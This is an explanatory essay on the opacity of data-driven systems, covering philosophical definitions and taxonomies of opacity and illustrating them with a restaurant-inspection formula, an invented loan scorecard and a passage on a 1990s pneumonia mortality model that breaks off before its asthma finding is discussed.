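# Why the opacity of data-driven systems matters for judging both what they do and what they should do

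## What opacity is, and two ways of assessing a system

Opacity, in the philosophy of science and the ethics of computing, is a person's lack of knowledge about how a system arrives at its results. Philosophers took up the subject in connection with computer simulations, which perform more calculations than anyone could check. Much of the discussion now concerns machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues (2021) note in their literature review, *The Ethics of Algorithms*, that schools, hospitals, banks, courts and governments increasingly rely on algorithms for significant decisions.

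Some questions about data-driven systems are about what a system does and whether its results deserve belief. Others are about whether anyone ought to use it in that way. Opacity may be an obstacle to answering either kind, depending on what there is to see inside the system and who is looking.

### What there is to look at

Suppose a city has 4,000 restaurants and enough inspectors to visit 40 of them a week. The health department would like to reach the dirty kitchens first. Its files hold the results of several years of inspections. For each inspection they also show how many complaints diners had filed in the previous year (c), how many months had gone by since the last visit (m), and whether that last visit had turned up a serious violation (v, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no). A contractor feeds these records to a learning algorithm, a procedure that adjusts a set of numerical weights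 little by little until the scores it computes from c, m and v match the inspectors' findings as closely as possible. Say the outcome is this formula:

score = 0.6c + 0.1m + 1.5v

A kitchen with two complaints, ten months since the last visit and an earlier violation scores 1.2 + 1.0 + 1.5 = 3.7. Every Monday the department ranks all 4,000 kitchens by score and sends its inspectors to the top 40.

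This is a small data-driven system, because its outputs depend on patterns extracted from data and not only on rules that a person wrote. Somebody who asks to see inside it might want any of five things. The first is the data, the old records, which reflect where inspectors used to go and how strict they were. The second is the target variable, the measurable quantity that the system learns to predict, which here is whether the inspector recorded a serious violation. The department really cares about diners falling ill, but its files don't contain that, so the recorded violation serves as a proxy, or measurable stand-in. The third is the learned model, which is the formula with its weights. The fourth is a single computation, such as the sum that came to 3.7 for one kitchen. The fifth is the set of rules for using the output, which here call for forty visits each Monday, starting with the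 highest score. The formula doesn't determine those rules, so the department could use the same scores to shut kitchens without a visit, which would affect owners very differently.

Having one of the five does not mean having the others. The formula doesn't show that inspectors spent years avoiding the far side of the river. An owner who gets her own calculation in writing still doesn't know whether 3.7 means a visit next week or next year.

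In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) points out that developers choose the kind of model, the learning algorithm and the material to learn from, but the learning process sets the values of the parameters, including the weights. A model with only three weights is still easy to understand, because anyone who remembers some school algebra can read its formula. But in a neural network, a model built from layers of simple connected units, the weights interact in ways that make it almost impossible to follow how an input turns into an output. Zednik thinks even a complete list of the weights may be of little use, because many such networks represent abstract features of their data that do not correspond to individual weights.

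### Humphreys' definition

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science at the University of Virginia, brought opacity into the philosophical literature. In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* he called the relation between the initial and final states of many simulations "epistemically opaque", on the ground that nobody can directly inspect and verify most of the steps in between. (Beisbart (2021) quotes the passage in *Opacity thought through*, a long critical study of the idea.) Humphreys turned the remark into a definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), which the journal *Synthese* printed in 2009 and which most writers cite by that year. It comes in a weaker and a stronger version:

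- A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if there is, at t, at least one epistemically relevant element of the process that X does not know.
- A process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

On this definition, a system is opaque only relative to a particular person at a particular time. The inspection formula may be opaque to the restaurant owner and clear to the contractor's engineer, and it may stop being opaque to the owner once someone has explained it to her. Because of the word "all" in the definition, one missing element is enough for opacity, and a process can be essentially opaque even if anyone could learn any single element of it. A person could check any one addition in a climate simulation but not every addition, which is the situation Humphreys had in mind.

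Zednik reads "impossible" in the definition of essential opacity as a practical limit set by time, money and computing power, not a logical one. If that is right, what counts as essentially opaque can change, because better analytic tools let people do more with the same resources. The phrase "given the nature of X" suggests a more permanent limit, but on both readings a simulation with billions of steps is essentially opaque to present-day humans.

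The definition's weakness is the phrase "epistemically relevant". Humphreys lets relevance depend on the kind of process, and observes that one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to mention. Beisbart argues that this phrase leads to a dilemma. If the elements of a simulation are large chunks, such as the solution of the equations for one moment in time, they are plainly relevant, but there are few enough for a scientist to know, so the simulation isn't opaque. If they are tiny, such as single additions, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant, so again opacity doesn't follow. Making relevance depend on what the agent wants to find out doesn't help, because a process would then not be opaque to anybody who didn't care about it.

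Zednik defines a relevant element as one that a person can cite to explain another element or the final output. Different people need different elements. The engineer who has to repair the inspection system needs the weights, while the owner needs to know that two complaints and last year's violation put her on the list. This leaves the worry about people who do not care. A fairly natural reply is that a person's task determines what is relevant, whether or not they take an interest in it. A head of department who has never wondered where the old records came from must still defend the Monday list before the city council, and that duty determines much of what she needs to know. People will disagree about what a given job requires, but they already do. A system is therefore opaque to a person who does not know the elements of it that matter for their task.

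Beisbart prefers to define opacity as a matter of degree, so that a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition fits ordinary speech better and allows comparisons between methods. However, it refers to humans in general, so it leaves out interesting differences between people, such as how well a restaurant owner and an engineer understand the same formula.

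### Where the ignorance comes from

Humphreys defines opacity as a lack of the relevant knowledge but leaves open why someone lacks it. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three sources of opacity in systems that classify and rank people or things, such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring: intentional secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics of machine learning algorithms together with the scale at which people apply them. The blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* objects that Burrell never defines opacity and that her third form is a variant of Humphreys' notion. Both points seem fair, but they do little to weaken her account, because a list of causes is compatible with a definition of the condition.

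The remedy for opacity depends on its cause, which is the main point of *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann et al., 2023). If the contractor keeps the inspection formula as a trade secret, a court order to disclose it would remove the opacity at once. If the formula is public but the owner can't read it, publishing it again wouldn't help, though a plain-language letter might. If the contractor replaces the formula with a neural network that takes in thousands of measurements per kitchen, neither the order nor the letter would help much.

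That last kind of opacity affects the learning process as well as the prediction. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes prediction opacity, which concerns the finished model, from learning opacity, which concerns the process that produced it, and observes that designers with full access to that process may still not understand how the network learns. Humphreys made a related point in 2021, when he described deep neural networks as having "representational opacity". This opacity can remain even when an engineer can read every number in the network because, as *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains, the quantities that the network constructs may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field.

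*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) holds that virtually all machine learning systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice (their users lack the skills to interrogate them) and in principle (no human is in a position to understand them). This claim covers core aspects of training and functioning. It does not cover the target variable or the rules of use, which a department can usually write down on one sheet of paper however large the network is. Someone whose task depends on those two things may find an enormous model perfectly clear for their purposes.

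The data can be harder to understand than the sheet of paper suggests. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks knowledge of the system. In shallow opacity, the people affected do not know what the system does, but the institution could find out and tell them. In standard opacity, the experts do not know either. In deep opacity, even ideal experts cannot know, and Müller's example is the information hidden in a dataset. Nobody can guarantee that a set of records is anonymous, because nobody can foresee what later methods, or a combination with other records, will reveal. For example, the dates on which kitchens closed look harmless, but comparing them with a calendar of religious holidays may reveal the religion of the people who run them.

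### Two kinds of assessment

Epistemic assessment asks what a system does, how reliably it does it, and what grounds there are for believing its outputs. In the inspection case, this means asking whether high-scoring kitchens have more violations, whether the formula still works in a neighbourhood with few old records, and whether complaints reflect dirty kitchens or just fussy customers. Normative assessment asks what the system should do, and whether its use is fair, legitimate and justifiable to the people it affects. Even a perfectly reliable score would not settle whether a department should spread its visits evenly instead of focusing on high-risk kitchens, or whether it is fair that a competitor's malicious complaint moves a kitchen up the list.

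The best-known attempt to sort ethical concerns along this line is *The ethics of algorithms* (Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2016). It starts from the idea that people use algorithms to turn data into evidence for a conclusion, which then triggers an action. Because algorithms do this in complex and partly autonomous ways, it is hard to say who is responsible for the effects. Of the paper's six concerns, three are about the evidence and count as epistemic, and two are about the action and count as normative. Tsamados and colleagues, who kept these categories when they updated the review, describe the sixth, traceability, as relevant for both epistemic and normative purposes.

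| Concern | Kind | What it means | In the inspection example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive evidence | Epistemic | Correlations and probabilities may be too weak a ground for action | Complaints go together with violations in the records, but nobody knows why |
| Inscrutable evidence | Epistemic | People cannot follow the connection between data and conclusion | The owner cannot find out what put her kitchen on the list |
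| Misguided evidence | Epistemic | A conclusion is only as reliable, and as neutral, as its data | Inspectors skipped some districts, so violations there never entered the files |
| Unfair outcomes | Normative | The action treats some people unjustly | Equally clean kitchens get twice as many visits in one district as in another |
| Transformative effects | Normative | The system gradually changes how people see and organise things | Officials begin to treat a low score as the meaning of "clean" |
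| Traceability | Both | It is hard to find the cause of a harm and the party to blame | Diners fall ill at a low-ranked kitchen, and contractor and department blame each other |

Tsamados and colleagues discuss opacity at length under inscrutable evidence, which is an epistemic concern, but they list lack of transparency among the normative concerns when they introduce the map. This may be loose drafting, or it may reflect a real difficulty, because the same ignorance that keeps the owner from checking her score also keeps her from arguing that the visit was unfair.

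The map also offers some support to the opposite view. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI*, a web page that restates the six concerns, notes that one can judge whether an action is acceptable independently of the quality of the evidence behind it, and can find an action discriminatory solely from its effect on a protected group. A tally of visits by district would be enough for that judgment, and anyone with the department's visit log could make one without seeing the formula. The tally would show a disparity but would not by itself show what produced it or what to change, so at this point the normative question starts to depend on the epistemic one.

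Tsamados and colleagues follow Floridi and Turilli in calling transparency a "pro-ethical condition", something that can help or hinder other ethical aims without being an aim itself. Too much information can overwhelm people and leave them understanding less. Restaurant owners who learn the weights can learn to game them, and Tsamados and colleagues add that people with higher digital literacy are mostly the ones able to do this, which creates another inequality.

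### Why opacity troubles people

Müller traces people's objections to opacity to the human practice of explaining and justifying what we do, especially our decisions. A computer system that rejects a credit card application without comment breaks with that practice, and the applicant naturally suspects that the decision rested on the wrong criteria, perhaps ones that discriminate against foreigners. Müller argues that an applicant who asks "why?" wants a justification in terms of reasons as well as a causal explanation. He concludes that the debate about opacity belongs mainly to normative discourse.

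The distinction between causes and reasons is a good one, as the inspection formula shows. "Each month since your last visit adds 0.1" correctly explains what causes part of a score, but it gives the owner no reason to accept that the passing of months should count against her. The department might give her one without mentioning weights, such as that standards in kitchens tend to slip when nobody has inspected them for a while, and that last year's visits supported this.

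Müller's argument for his conclusion is less secure. He relies on a revised definition from *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018), which counts a process as opaque to someone who cannot access and survey all the steps of its justification. But "justification" has a narrower meaning there. As Beisbart reconstructs it, the steps justify a simulation's outcome if the outcome follows correctly from the starting conditions and the model's assumptions. The sum 1.2 + 1.0 + 1.5 = 3.7 passes that test, but the owner's complaint is not about arithmetic. The word therefore covers two demands, that a result follows from its inputs and that the people who act on it can defend the action to those it affects. Surveying every step would meet the first demand but might do nothing to meet the second.

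Müller asks only for "justification to an extent", because people hardly ever know all the relevant facts about their own actions. The standard for justifying those actions also varies with the stakes, from very strict in legal decisions to quite relaxed elsewhere. He expects the justification to come from the humans who use the system and does not require the machine to explain itself.

### The claim in three strengths

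Three claims differ on how far the two assessments depend on seeing inside a system. The strong claim is that nobody can properly judge what a system does, or whether its use is right, without access to its inside. The purpose-relative claim is that only some purposes require a look inside, so one has to ask each time who is assessing the system, for what task, and which of the five things they need. The testing claim is that nobody needs to see inside a system if people have tested its performance well enough. Durán and Formanek defend something close to the epistemic half of the testing claim. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a reliable process justifies belief in its outputs whether or not anyone can follow the process.

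A single sound assessment made entirely from outside would refute the strong claim. The testing claim is harder to state precisely. If a system passes its tests and someone who reads the model then finds a dangerous fault, a defender of the claim can reply that the tests were not good enough. If that reply is always allowed, the claim is trivially true. The claim must therefore refer to tests that competent people could have recognised as adequate before anyone read the model. It must also specify what the tests measure, since a score that predicts recorded violations very well may be poor at predicting illness among diners.

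## One loan model and the six kinds of people who deal with it

If opacity depends on a person's task, it helps to start with who deals with a system and what each of them has to do. Zednik takes his list of these people from Tomsett and co-authors, who published it in 2018 with the example of a system that estimates the risk of a loan. The system learns from the income, age, home address and repayments of past borrowers, and gives each new applicant a risk value. Six kinds of people deal with the system, though one bank employee may fill two of the roles.

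### What each role requires

The operator is the bank teller who types in an applicant's details and receives the output. She has to know which fields to fill in, in what format, and which number to pass on. If the system expects a date of birth as year, month, day and she enters it the other way round, the output is meaningless. She needs no mathematics, but she does need some knowledge of banking to decide whether a payment that arrived three days late counts as missed.

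The executor, perhaps a colleague in the back office, uses the system's output to make the decision. In Zednik's example the system returns 0.794, and an executor who doesn't know that this indicates a fairly high risk can't make a sensible decision. A good executor would also want to know how often such values turn out wrong, which takes some statistics as well as experience of lending.

The decision-subject is the applicant, whose loan the output helps to decide. She needs to know which factors counted for or against her. Data-subjects are the earlier borrowers whose records the algorithm learned from, and they need to know what the bank still stores about them. Neither group needs to be able to program, but both need enough legal knowledge to realise that they can ask for this information. The applicant also knows whether the facts in her file are true, which nobody at the bank knows.

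Creators build and maintain the system. They need to know the variables between input and output, which may be single weights or more abstract categories that the system has learned. Zednik imagines a loan model that combines its inputs into a category like "foolhardy" and assigns a high risk to a man who once fell for a Ponzi scheme, although a bank employee would notice nothing odd about him. An engineer who wants to change that result has to find the category first, which takes knowledge of programming and statistics.

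Examiners, such as regulators, auditors and lawyers, check whether the system complies with the law. For instance, they need to find out whether it has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk. This requires them to understand both discrimination law and statistical evidence.

Some philosophers deny that opacity keeps anyone except creators from doing their job. Zednik replies that they overlook how many kinds of people deal with these systems. His reply works well for examiners and applicants. It works less well for the teller who doesn't know a date format, because her problem looks more like missing instructions than opacity. Still, she lacks information her task requires, so it seems reasonable to call her case a kind of opacity that is very easy to fix.

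Zednik sets aside the differences between people in the same role, which can be large. One loan applicant may be an accountant, while another may struggle to read the bank's letter. Both need to know the same things because they share a role, but whether they can learn them from a given document depends on their literacy and knowledge of the field.

### An invented scorecard

The following scorecard is invented, and much cruder than a real one. A developer has fitted it to the records of earlier loans:

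score = 300 + 2 × (income in thousands of euros) + 10 × (years at current address) − 60 × (missed payments)

The bank approves anyone with 380 points or more. An applicant earns 35,000 euros and has lived at her address for two years, and her file shows one missed payment. She scores 300 + 70 + 20 − 60 = 330 points, so the bank turns her down. The missed payment belongs to another customer with a similar name. Without it, she would have scored 390 points and got the loan.

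The developer knows everything about the formula. He can reproduce any score and predict the effect of any change. He can also spot odd results. For example, someone with no income reaches 380 after eight years at the same address if the file shows no missed payments. He needs only arithmetic to find this case and a little knowledge of lending to see that it is a fault. However, he does not know that the applicant's record is wrong. He can see a 1 in her file, but he cannot tell from the formula whether she paid.

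If the bank publishes the formula, the applicant learns that a missed payment lowers a score by 60 points, but not that the bank has recorded one against her. If she is good with numbers, she can work out that she should have had 390 points, and the refusal will make her suspicious. If the letter also gives her score, she can see that she is 60 points short. One missed payment would explain the gap, but so would a teller typing her income as 5 instead of 35, because 30,000 euros of income is also worth 60 points. She needs the recorded values to know which mistake to complain about.

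The examiner wants to know whether the points for years at an address penalise migrants. The formula doesn't include country of birth. Suppose, again hypothetically, that foreign-born applicants have lived at their current address for three years on average and other applicants for nine. That difference puts the average foreign-born applicant 60 points behind, as much as a missed payment would. The examiner can discover this only from applicants' records that include country of birth, which the bank may never have collected. To judge whether the gap is unfair, she would also want to know whether years at an address predict repayment as well for recent arrivals as for everyone else.

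### What, why, how and where

Zednik uses the work of David Marr to describe more generally what each role requires. Marr, a vision scientist, argued in 1982 that a full explanation of an information-processing system answers different questions at three levels. The computational level concerns what the system does and why, the algorithmic level how it does it, and the implementational level where in the hardware this happens.

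A what-question is about the function from inputs to outputs, for example that 35, 2 and 1 give 330. A why-question is about which feature of the world that function tracks. Zednik illustrates the difference with a probably apocryphal story about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs. It sorted the pictures correctly, but all the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud. The network was sorting the pictures by weather, which someone who checked only its outputs would have missed.

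How-questions concern the steps between input and output. Zednik describes an experiment by Hupkes and co-authors (2018) on networks that evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). One method works out each bracket first: 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. Another goes from left to right and flips the signs as it removes brackets: 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. Both methods give the same answer, so correct answers alone can't show which one a network uses. But after reading the 3, a network using the bracket method should hold −1 in memory, and one using the left-to-right method should hold 6. The researchers trained small secondary networks to read off the intermediate values, and the values they found fitted the left-to-right method better.

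Zednik assigns what-questions to operators and why-questions to executors, examiners and both kinds of subject. He assigns how- and where-questions mostly to creators. But a borrower may also care where the bank stores her data, because laws differ between countries, and investigators may need to locate the data in a wrecked self-driving car.

He concludes from this that many people could have the transparency they need without opening the black box, because what- and why-questions call for "looking out" at the system's environment, and only how- and where-questions call for looking inside it. That is true if "inside" means the steps between input and output. But someone outside the bank normally can't see the training data, the target variable or the rules for using the output either. The examiner of the scorecard needs the old records, though not the intermediate steps.

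His division is also a little too neat for the applicant, because anyone who wants to contest a decision is likely to need some of the what as well as the why. He thinks European data protection law lets her ask which factors contributed to a decision, but not how the bank represents or calculates them. The reason, which he finds compelling, is that her data belong to her while the data structures and processes belong to the company. But if she learns only that a missed payment contributed, she can't tell whether it made the difference. For that she needs to know that it took 60 points off her score and that she fell 50 short, and those numbers are part of the function.

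### Algorithm, code and run

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides up the system rather than the people who deal with it. She considers only the opacity that troubles skilled creators and users, leaving aside secrecy and technical illiteracy, two of the sources of opacity that Burrell listed. One of her examples is the Large Hadron Collider, where software discards all but 100 of the 600 million particle collisions that detectors register each second. Physicists have considered using deep learning for the sorting, but some dislike the idea because they could no longer check why a collision was discarded.

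Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it actually ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

One kind of transparency does not guarantee another. Programmers can write the same algorithm in many different ways, so knowing the algorithm doesn't tell anyone what the code looks like. Large climate models are built up piece by piece, and modellers keep them going with "kludges", patches that work but have no basis in theory. Enough of these can change what the whole model computes, so climate scientists may understand every line of a patch and still not know what algorithm the model follows. Machine learning involves at least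 two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that results from it, and Creel applies functional transparency to both.

Run transparency can reveal faults that don't appear in the algorithm or the code. *Contextual Trust* (2023) cites Creel's example of cosmic rays damaging detector equipment, which someone might discover only with physical access to the machine. The scorecard could fail at each of the three levels. The formula might be a bad one. The code might treat an empty "years at address" field as zero, a rule that isn't in the formula. Or the formula and code might both be fine, but the run might use another customer's missed payment.

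*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) considers the program Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used in 1976 to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Nobody can follow the program's whole run in practice, but the algorithm and the code are transparent, and the paper holds that mathematicians can therefore trust the run unless they find some reason for doubt. The scorecard seems to meet the same condition, yet the applicant's result is wrong. The difference probably lies in the input. Appel and Haken's program worked on mathematical objects. The bank's program works on reports about people, which may be false or concern somebody else, and knowing the algorithm and the code gives no reason to trust those reports.

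*Transparency as Answerability* (2026), which models what information each role in an organisation can access, also treats Creel's three kinds of transparency as separable and says that their usefulness depends on the task. It deliberately leaves out whether people can understand the answers available to them. This simplifies the model, but understanding the answers may be the main difficulty for a bank's customers.

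### Opacity about the system and opacity about the world

In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine argue that what counts as opaque depends on people's purposes, background knowledge and cognitive abilities. They object to treating neural networks as opaque and decision trees or simple formulas as transparent for every user. Some researchers who study human vision find deep networks more transparent than rule-based models, because a network shows how brain-like parts could produce sight. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease may find a decision tree and a deep network equally opaque, since neither shows the mechanism.

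The two authors then distinguish three forms of opacity. Access opacity is difficulty in understanding how the system itself is structured and how it works, and it can affect the training data, the training procedure or the learned model. Link opacity arises when the model gives too little information about what it models, such as the causes, mechanisms or laws at work. Semantic opacity arises when someone can't attach a meaning to what the model has learned or to the inferences it makes.

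The scorecard has almost no access opacity for anyone with the formula, and its terms are ordinary words. Zednik's imagined "foolhardy" category, by contrast, would be semantically opaque if nobody could name it. The scorecard does have a good deal of link opacity, however. The developer knows that long residence is correlated with repayment but not why. Maybe people who stay put have steadier jobs, or maybe the bank's reminders reach them. The correlation may be enough to predict who will repay, but it doesn't show whether an applicant who cancels her move will become a safer borrower.

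Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, describes a similar distinction, drawn by Florian Boge, between h-opacity, where an observer can't tell how a model operates, and w-opacity, where she can't tell what it represents. Greif observes that the two often occur together but don't have to. A model whose workings are opaque may still give intelligible predictions, and learning how a model works may not make clear what it represents.

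Facchini and Termine complain that Burrell and Creel focus too much on the inside of the system. This seems right about Creel, who has no category for link opacity. It is less fair to Burrell, because one of her three forms of opacity, "technical illiteracy", is about people. Facchini and Termine themselves relate their three causes of access opacity (designers' policies, users' skills and the system's complexity) to her three forms.

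### Enough information for somebody to do something

Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, define transparency, the opposite of opacity. Transparency is always of some thing X, for some audience A and some purpose P. X is transparent when relevant and understandable information about it is available and accessible to A and is sufficient for P. In moral transparency, the purpose is to give an account of how X supports or conflicts with relevant values and goals.

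The four conditions can fail separately. If the bank never recorded where the missed payment came from, the information isn't available. If the bank recorded this but won't release it, the information isn't accessible. Information in a footnote to a report that no search engine finds is hardly more accessible. A page of regression statistics may be accessible to the applicant but not understandable, and a leaflet about the bank's computers may be understandable but irrelevant to her refusal.

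Hayes and his colleagues separate transparency from openness, which is an attitude of people and organisations. A leak can make a secretive bank transparent, and an honest bank can publish so much that nobody learns anything. They also distinguish what an expert could understand from what a particular audience can, and illustrate both with credit scoring. An applicant who wants to contest a decision may need only a short explanation in everyday language. A civil society organisation assessing whether the tool is fair may need the training data, the rules for acting on scores, and a comparison of scores between groups.

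Hayes and colleagues think nobody is morally obliged to make an algorithm transparent if they can show that it will cause no harm where they deploy it, although they are wary of opaque systems in high-risk situations. For the scorecard, showing this would require records about migrants, even if nobody looked at the formula. Those records are sensitive, and Hayes and colleagues allow a bank to restrict them to a trustworthy auditor with real powers, which would make the system transparent to the auditor but leave it opaque to the public.

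### Justified input, procedure and output

Humphreys defined opacity by what an agent does not know, but he didn't say what knowing an algorithm amounts to. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, try to fill the gap with formal logic. They divide an algorithm into input, procedure and output, and call it opaque to an agent at a given time if she lacks justification for any of them. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", this becomes:

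opaque = ¬K(input) ∨ ¬□(procedure) ∨ ¬B(output)

K(input) means the agent knows which data went in, even if the data are incorrect. □(procedure) means she has evidence for a way of getting from the input to the output. B(output) means she believes the output. The logic represents her state of mind as a set of "worlds", the situations that might be the real one for all she knows, and each piece of evidence as a group of those worlds. She knows the input if it is present in every world. She has evidence for the procedure if it is present in every world of at least one group. She believes the output if every way of combining as much of her evidence as fits together leaves only worlds where the output is true.

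Suppose the refused applicant has the published formula and her score of 330, and can do the arithmetic. Two worlds are consistent with what she knows. In one, her file shows an income of 35,000 euros and a missed payment, and in the other it shows 5,000 euros and no missed payment. The formula and the score are the same in both worlds, so □(procedure) and B(output) hold. The input differs, so K(input) fails, and the scorecard is opaque to her. She cannot work out which file is hers, because both give the same score. Seeing her file would rule out one of the worlds and remove the opacity.

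Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2023), in *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity*, adapt the definition to classifiers, systems that sort items into classes. In their example someone gives a photo of a cat to a classifier that recognises dogs by the shape of the head (P1), the shape of the nose (P2) and the length of the whiskers (P3). The cat's head matches the pattern for dogs, but its nose and whiskers don't. The classifier is transparent to the user if three conditions hold:

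- Input: ¬K¬(P1(a) ∧ ¬P2(a) ∧ ¬P3(a)). She does not rule out that photo a has this combination of features.
- Procedure: for every possible photo x, □R(x, features of x, T(x)). She has evidence of a process R that leads from the features to a verdict on the target T, which is whether the picture shows a dog.
- Output: ¬B¬R(a, features of a, T(a)). She does not disbelieve the result for photo a.

This version is closer in structure to real machine learning, but its condition on the input is weaker. An applicant who has no idea what her file contains, and so rules nothing out, would satisfy it. The three logicians say that a user may fail the condition because she is unaware of one of the features, but their formula doesn't capture this. The earlier version, which required the user to know the input, fits the loan case better.

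The condition on the output also has an odd result. According to Petrolo and colleagues, a classifier that calls a cat a dog is opaque to a user who believes otherwise. But an engineer who has just found the faulty whisker measurement behind the error also disbelieves the output, and she understands very well how it came about. Disbelief is a reasonable sign that something needs explaining, but the person may already have the explanation.

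Neither version mentions a purpose. The scorecard's developer knows the input, has the procedure and believes the output, so the system is transparent to him, but he still can't tell the examiner whether it penalises migrants.

### Opaque to whom, in what context, for what purpose

These accounts suggest defining a system S as opaque to an agent A, in context C and for purpose P, if A does not know some element of S that she needs in C to achieve P. Knowing an element includes being able to use the information, so having a document in a language she can't read doesn't count. Creel's three kinds of opacity and the forms of access opacity help identify which element is missing. The six roles provide typical agents and purposes.

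With the formula published, the same scorecard is clear to some people for some purposes and opaque to the same people for others:

| Agent | Purpose | Is the formula enough? | What else the purpose requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Predict how a new weight would change a known applicant's score | Yes | Nothing |
| Developer | Tell whether the score penalises migrants | No | Records with country of birth, and repayment by group |
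| Applicant | Learn what lowers a score | Yes, if she can do the sums | Nothing |
| Applicant | Contest her refusal | No | Her recorded values, the threshold and the way to appeal |
| Teller | Enter an application correctly | No | Formats, and the bank's definition of a missed payment |
| Examiner | Check that the bank applied one rule to everybody | No | The inputs, score and decision for each applicant |

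Context is a separate factor because the elements an agent needs can change while her purpose stays the same. An examiner checking whether the scorecard is lawful needs less information in a country that bans only the direct use of birthplace than in one that also bans rules with unequal effects. Context also includes time, since the applicant's position changes on the day she receives her file.

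A bank could try to exploit the definition of transparency by declaring that the only purpose of its letters is to inform customers of the outcome. A letter that says "refused" would then make the system fully transparent. The definition doesn't prevent this, so purposes have to be based on something other than the bank's preference, such as the law, the duties of a job or what people owe to those they affect. Many disagreements about whether a system is transparent enough are probably about which purposes count.

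Opacity also comes in degrees. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that Humphreys' definition allows for this, although it reads like a yes-or-no test. The degree can vary with the person, the moment and the process. He interprets essential opacity as the level below which an agent's opacity cannot fall, given her capacities. The loan decision becomes less opaque to the applicant as she learns more. When she has only the refusal, there are many possible explanations. The formula and her score reduce them to two, and her file reduces them to one.

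San Pedro leaves open how to measure degrees of opacity and whether any measure could be objective. Counting the explanations a person still lacks works for a toy scorecard but hardly for a neural network. Her purpose at least sets an endpoint, since the opacity that matters is gone once she can do what she set out to do. Two people who haven't reached that point may still differ in how much more they would have to learn.

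### When the obstacle is not in the person

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning can't be explained by an agent's limitations, because it neither arises from them nor changes with them. He calls such cases agent-neutral and agent-independent. He disagrees with the usual accounts, which explain opacity by something the agent lacks, such as technical skill or good practice, or by the agent's nature, as Humphreys does.

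Some cases seem to fit this description. Facchini and Termine point out that engineers often have to convert raw data into another format before a deep network can learn from them, and that the conversion is usually irreversible. If the originals are gone, even a person with unlimited intelligence couldn't recover them. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* mentions systems that may rewrite their own programs while they operate, so that afterwards nobody can be certain which code was running. In a simpler case, suppose the bank deletes the old loan records once the developer has fitted his formula. Then neither the examiner nor anyone else who has only what the bank kept can find out whether those records favoured long-settled borrowers.

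This does not conflict with the four-place definition, which specifies what an agent lacks and for what purpose, but does not say that her limits are the reason. A relation between two things can be caused entirely by one of them. By deleting the records, the bank made the scorecard opaque to every examiner, but only for purposes that require those records. The deletion doesn't affect the teller, who can enter tomorrow's applications without them.

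Greif distinguishes views that treat opacity mainly as a property of the system from views that make it depend on an agent's means of access, and he favours the latter. He regards opacity as essential only to the extent that an agent has no realistic means of overcoming her constraints. The deleted records also meet that condition, since the examiner has no realistic means left. Alvarado could accept all this and still rightly insist that an explanation of the opacity should mention the deletion and not the examiner's abilities.

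He does disagree with Humphreys' stronger definition, which ties essential opacity to what is impossible "given the nature of X". The examiner cannot know what the deleted records contained, but not because of her nature. Either this case isn't essential opacity, although it is as permanent as any, or the definition must drop the phrase about her nature. In practice, different kinds of opacity need different remedies. Training helps an examiner who can't read the statistics, and better tools may help one who faces too many weights. When a bank has destroyed its records, the only remedy would have been an earlier rule requiring it to keep them.

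## A pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

Readers could find the faults in the invented scorecard with arithmetic and a little knowledge of lending. A real project in the 1990s used hospital records to predict deaths from pneumonia. It produced a rule written in plain words, but readers needed to know some medicine, and how hospitals treat their patients, to see what was wrong with it.

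### Predicting who would die

In 1987, pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States. Some of these patients would have been safe at home, where treatment is cheaper and more comfortable. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) aimed to identify as many of them as possible. They used the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988. Medical experts chose 46 facts about each patient that might affect survival, such as age, asthma, blood pressure and X-ray findings. The outcome to predict was death in hospital, which happened to about 11 percent of the patients.

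The researchers trained models by eight methods on 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352. The methods included a neural network, a program that learns if-then rules, and logistic regression, which gives each fact a fixed weight and turns the sum into a probability. One of the learned rules predicted death for anyone with a systolic blood pressure below 60. For each model, the researchers counted the deaths among the patients it marked as likely to survive. When a model marked about 30 percent of patients this way, fewer than 1.5 percent of them had died, whichever method was used.

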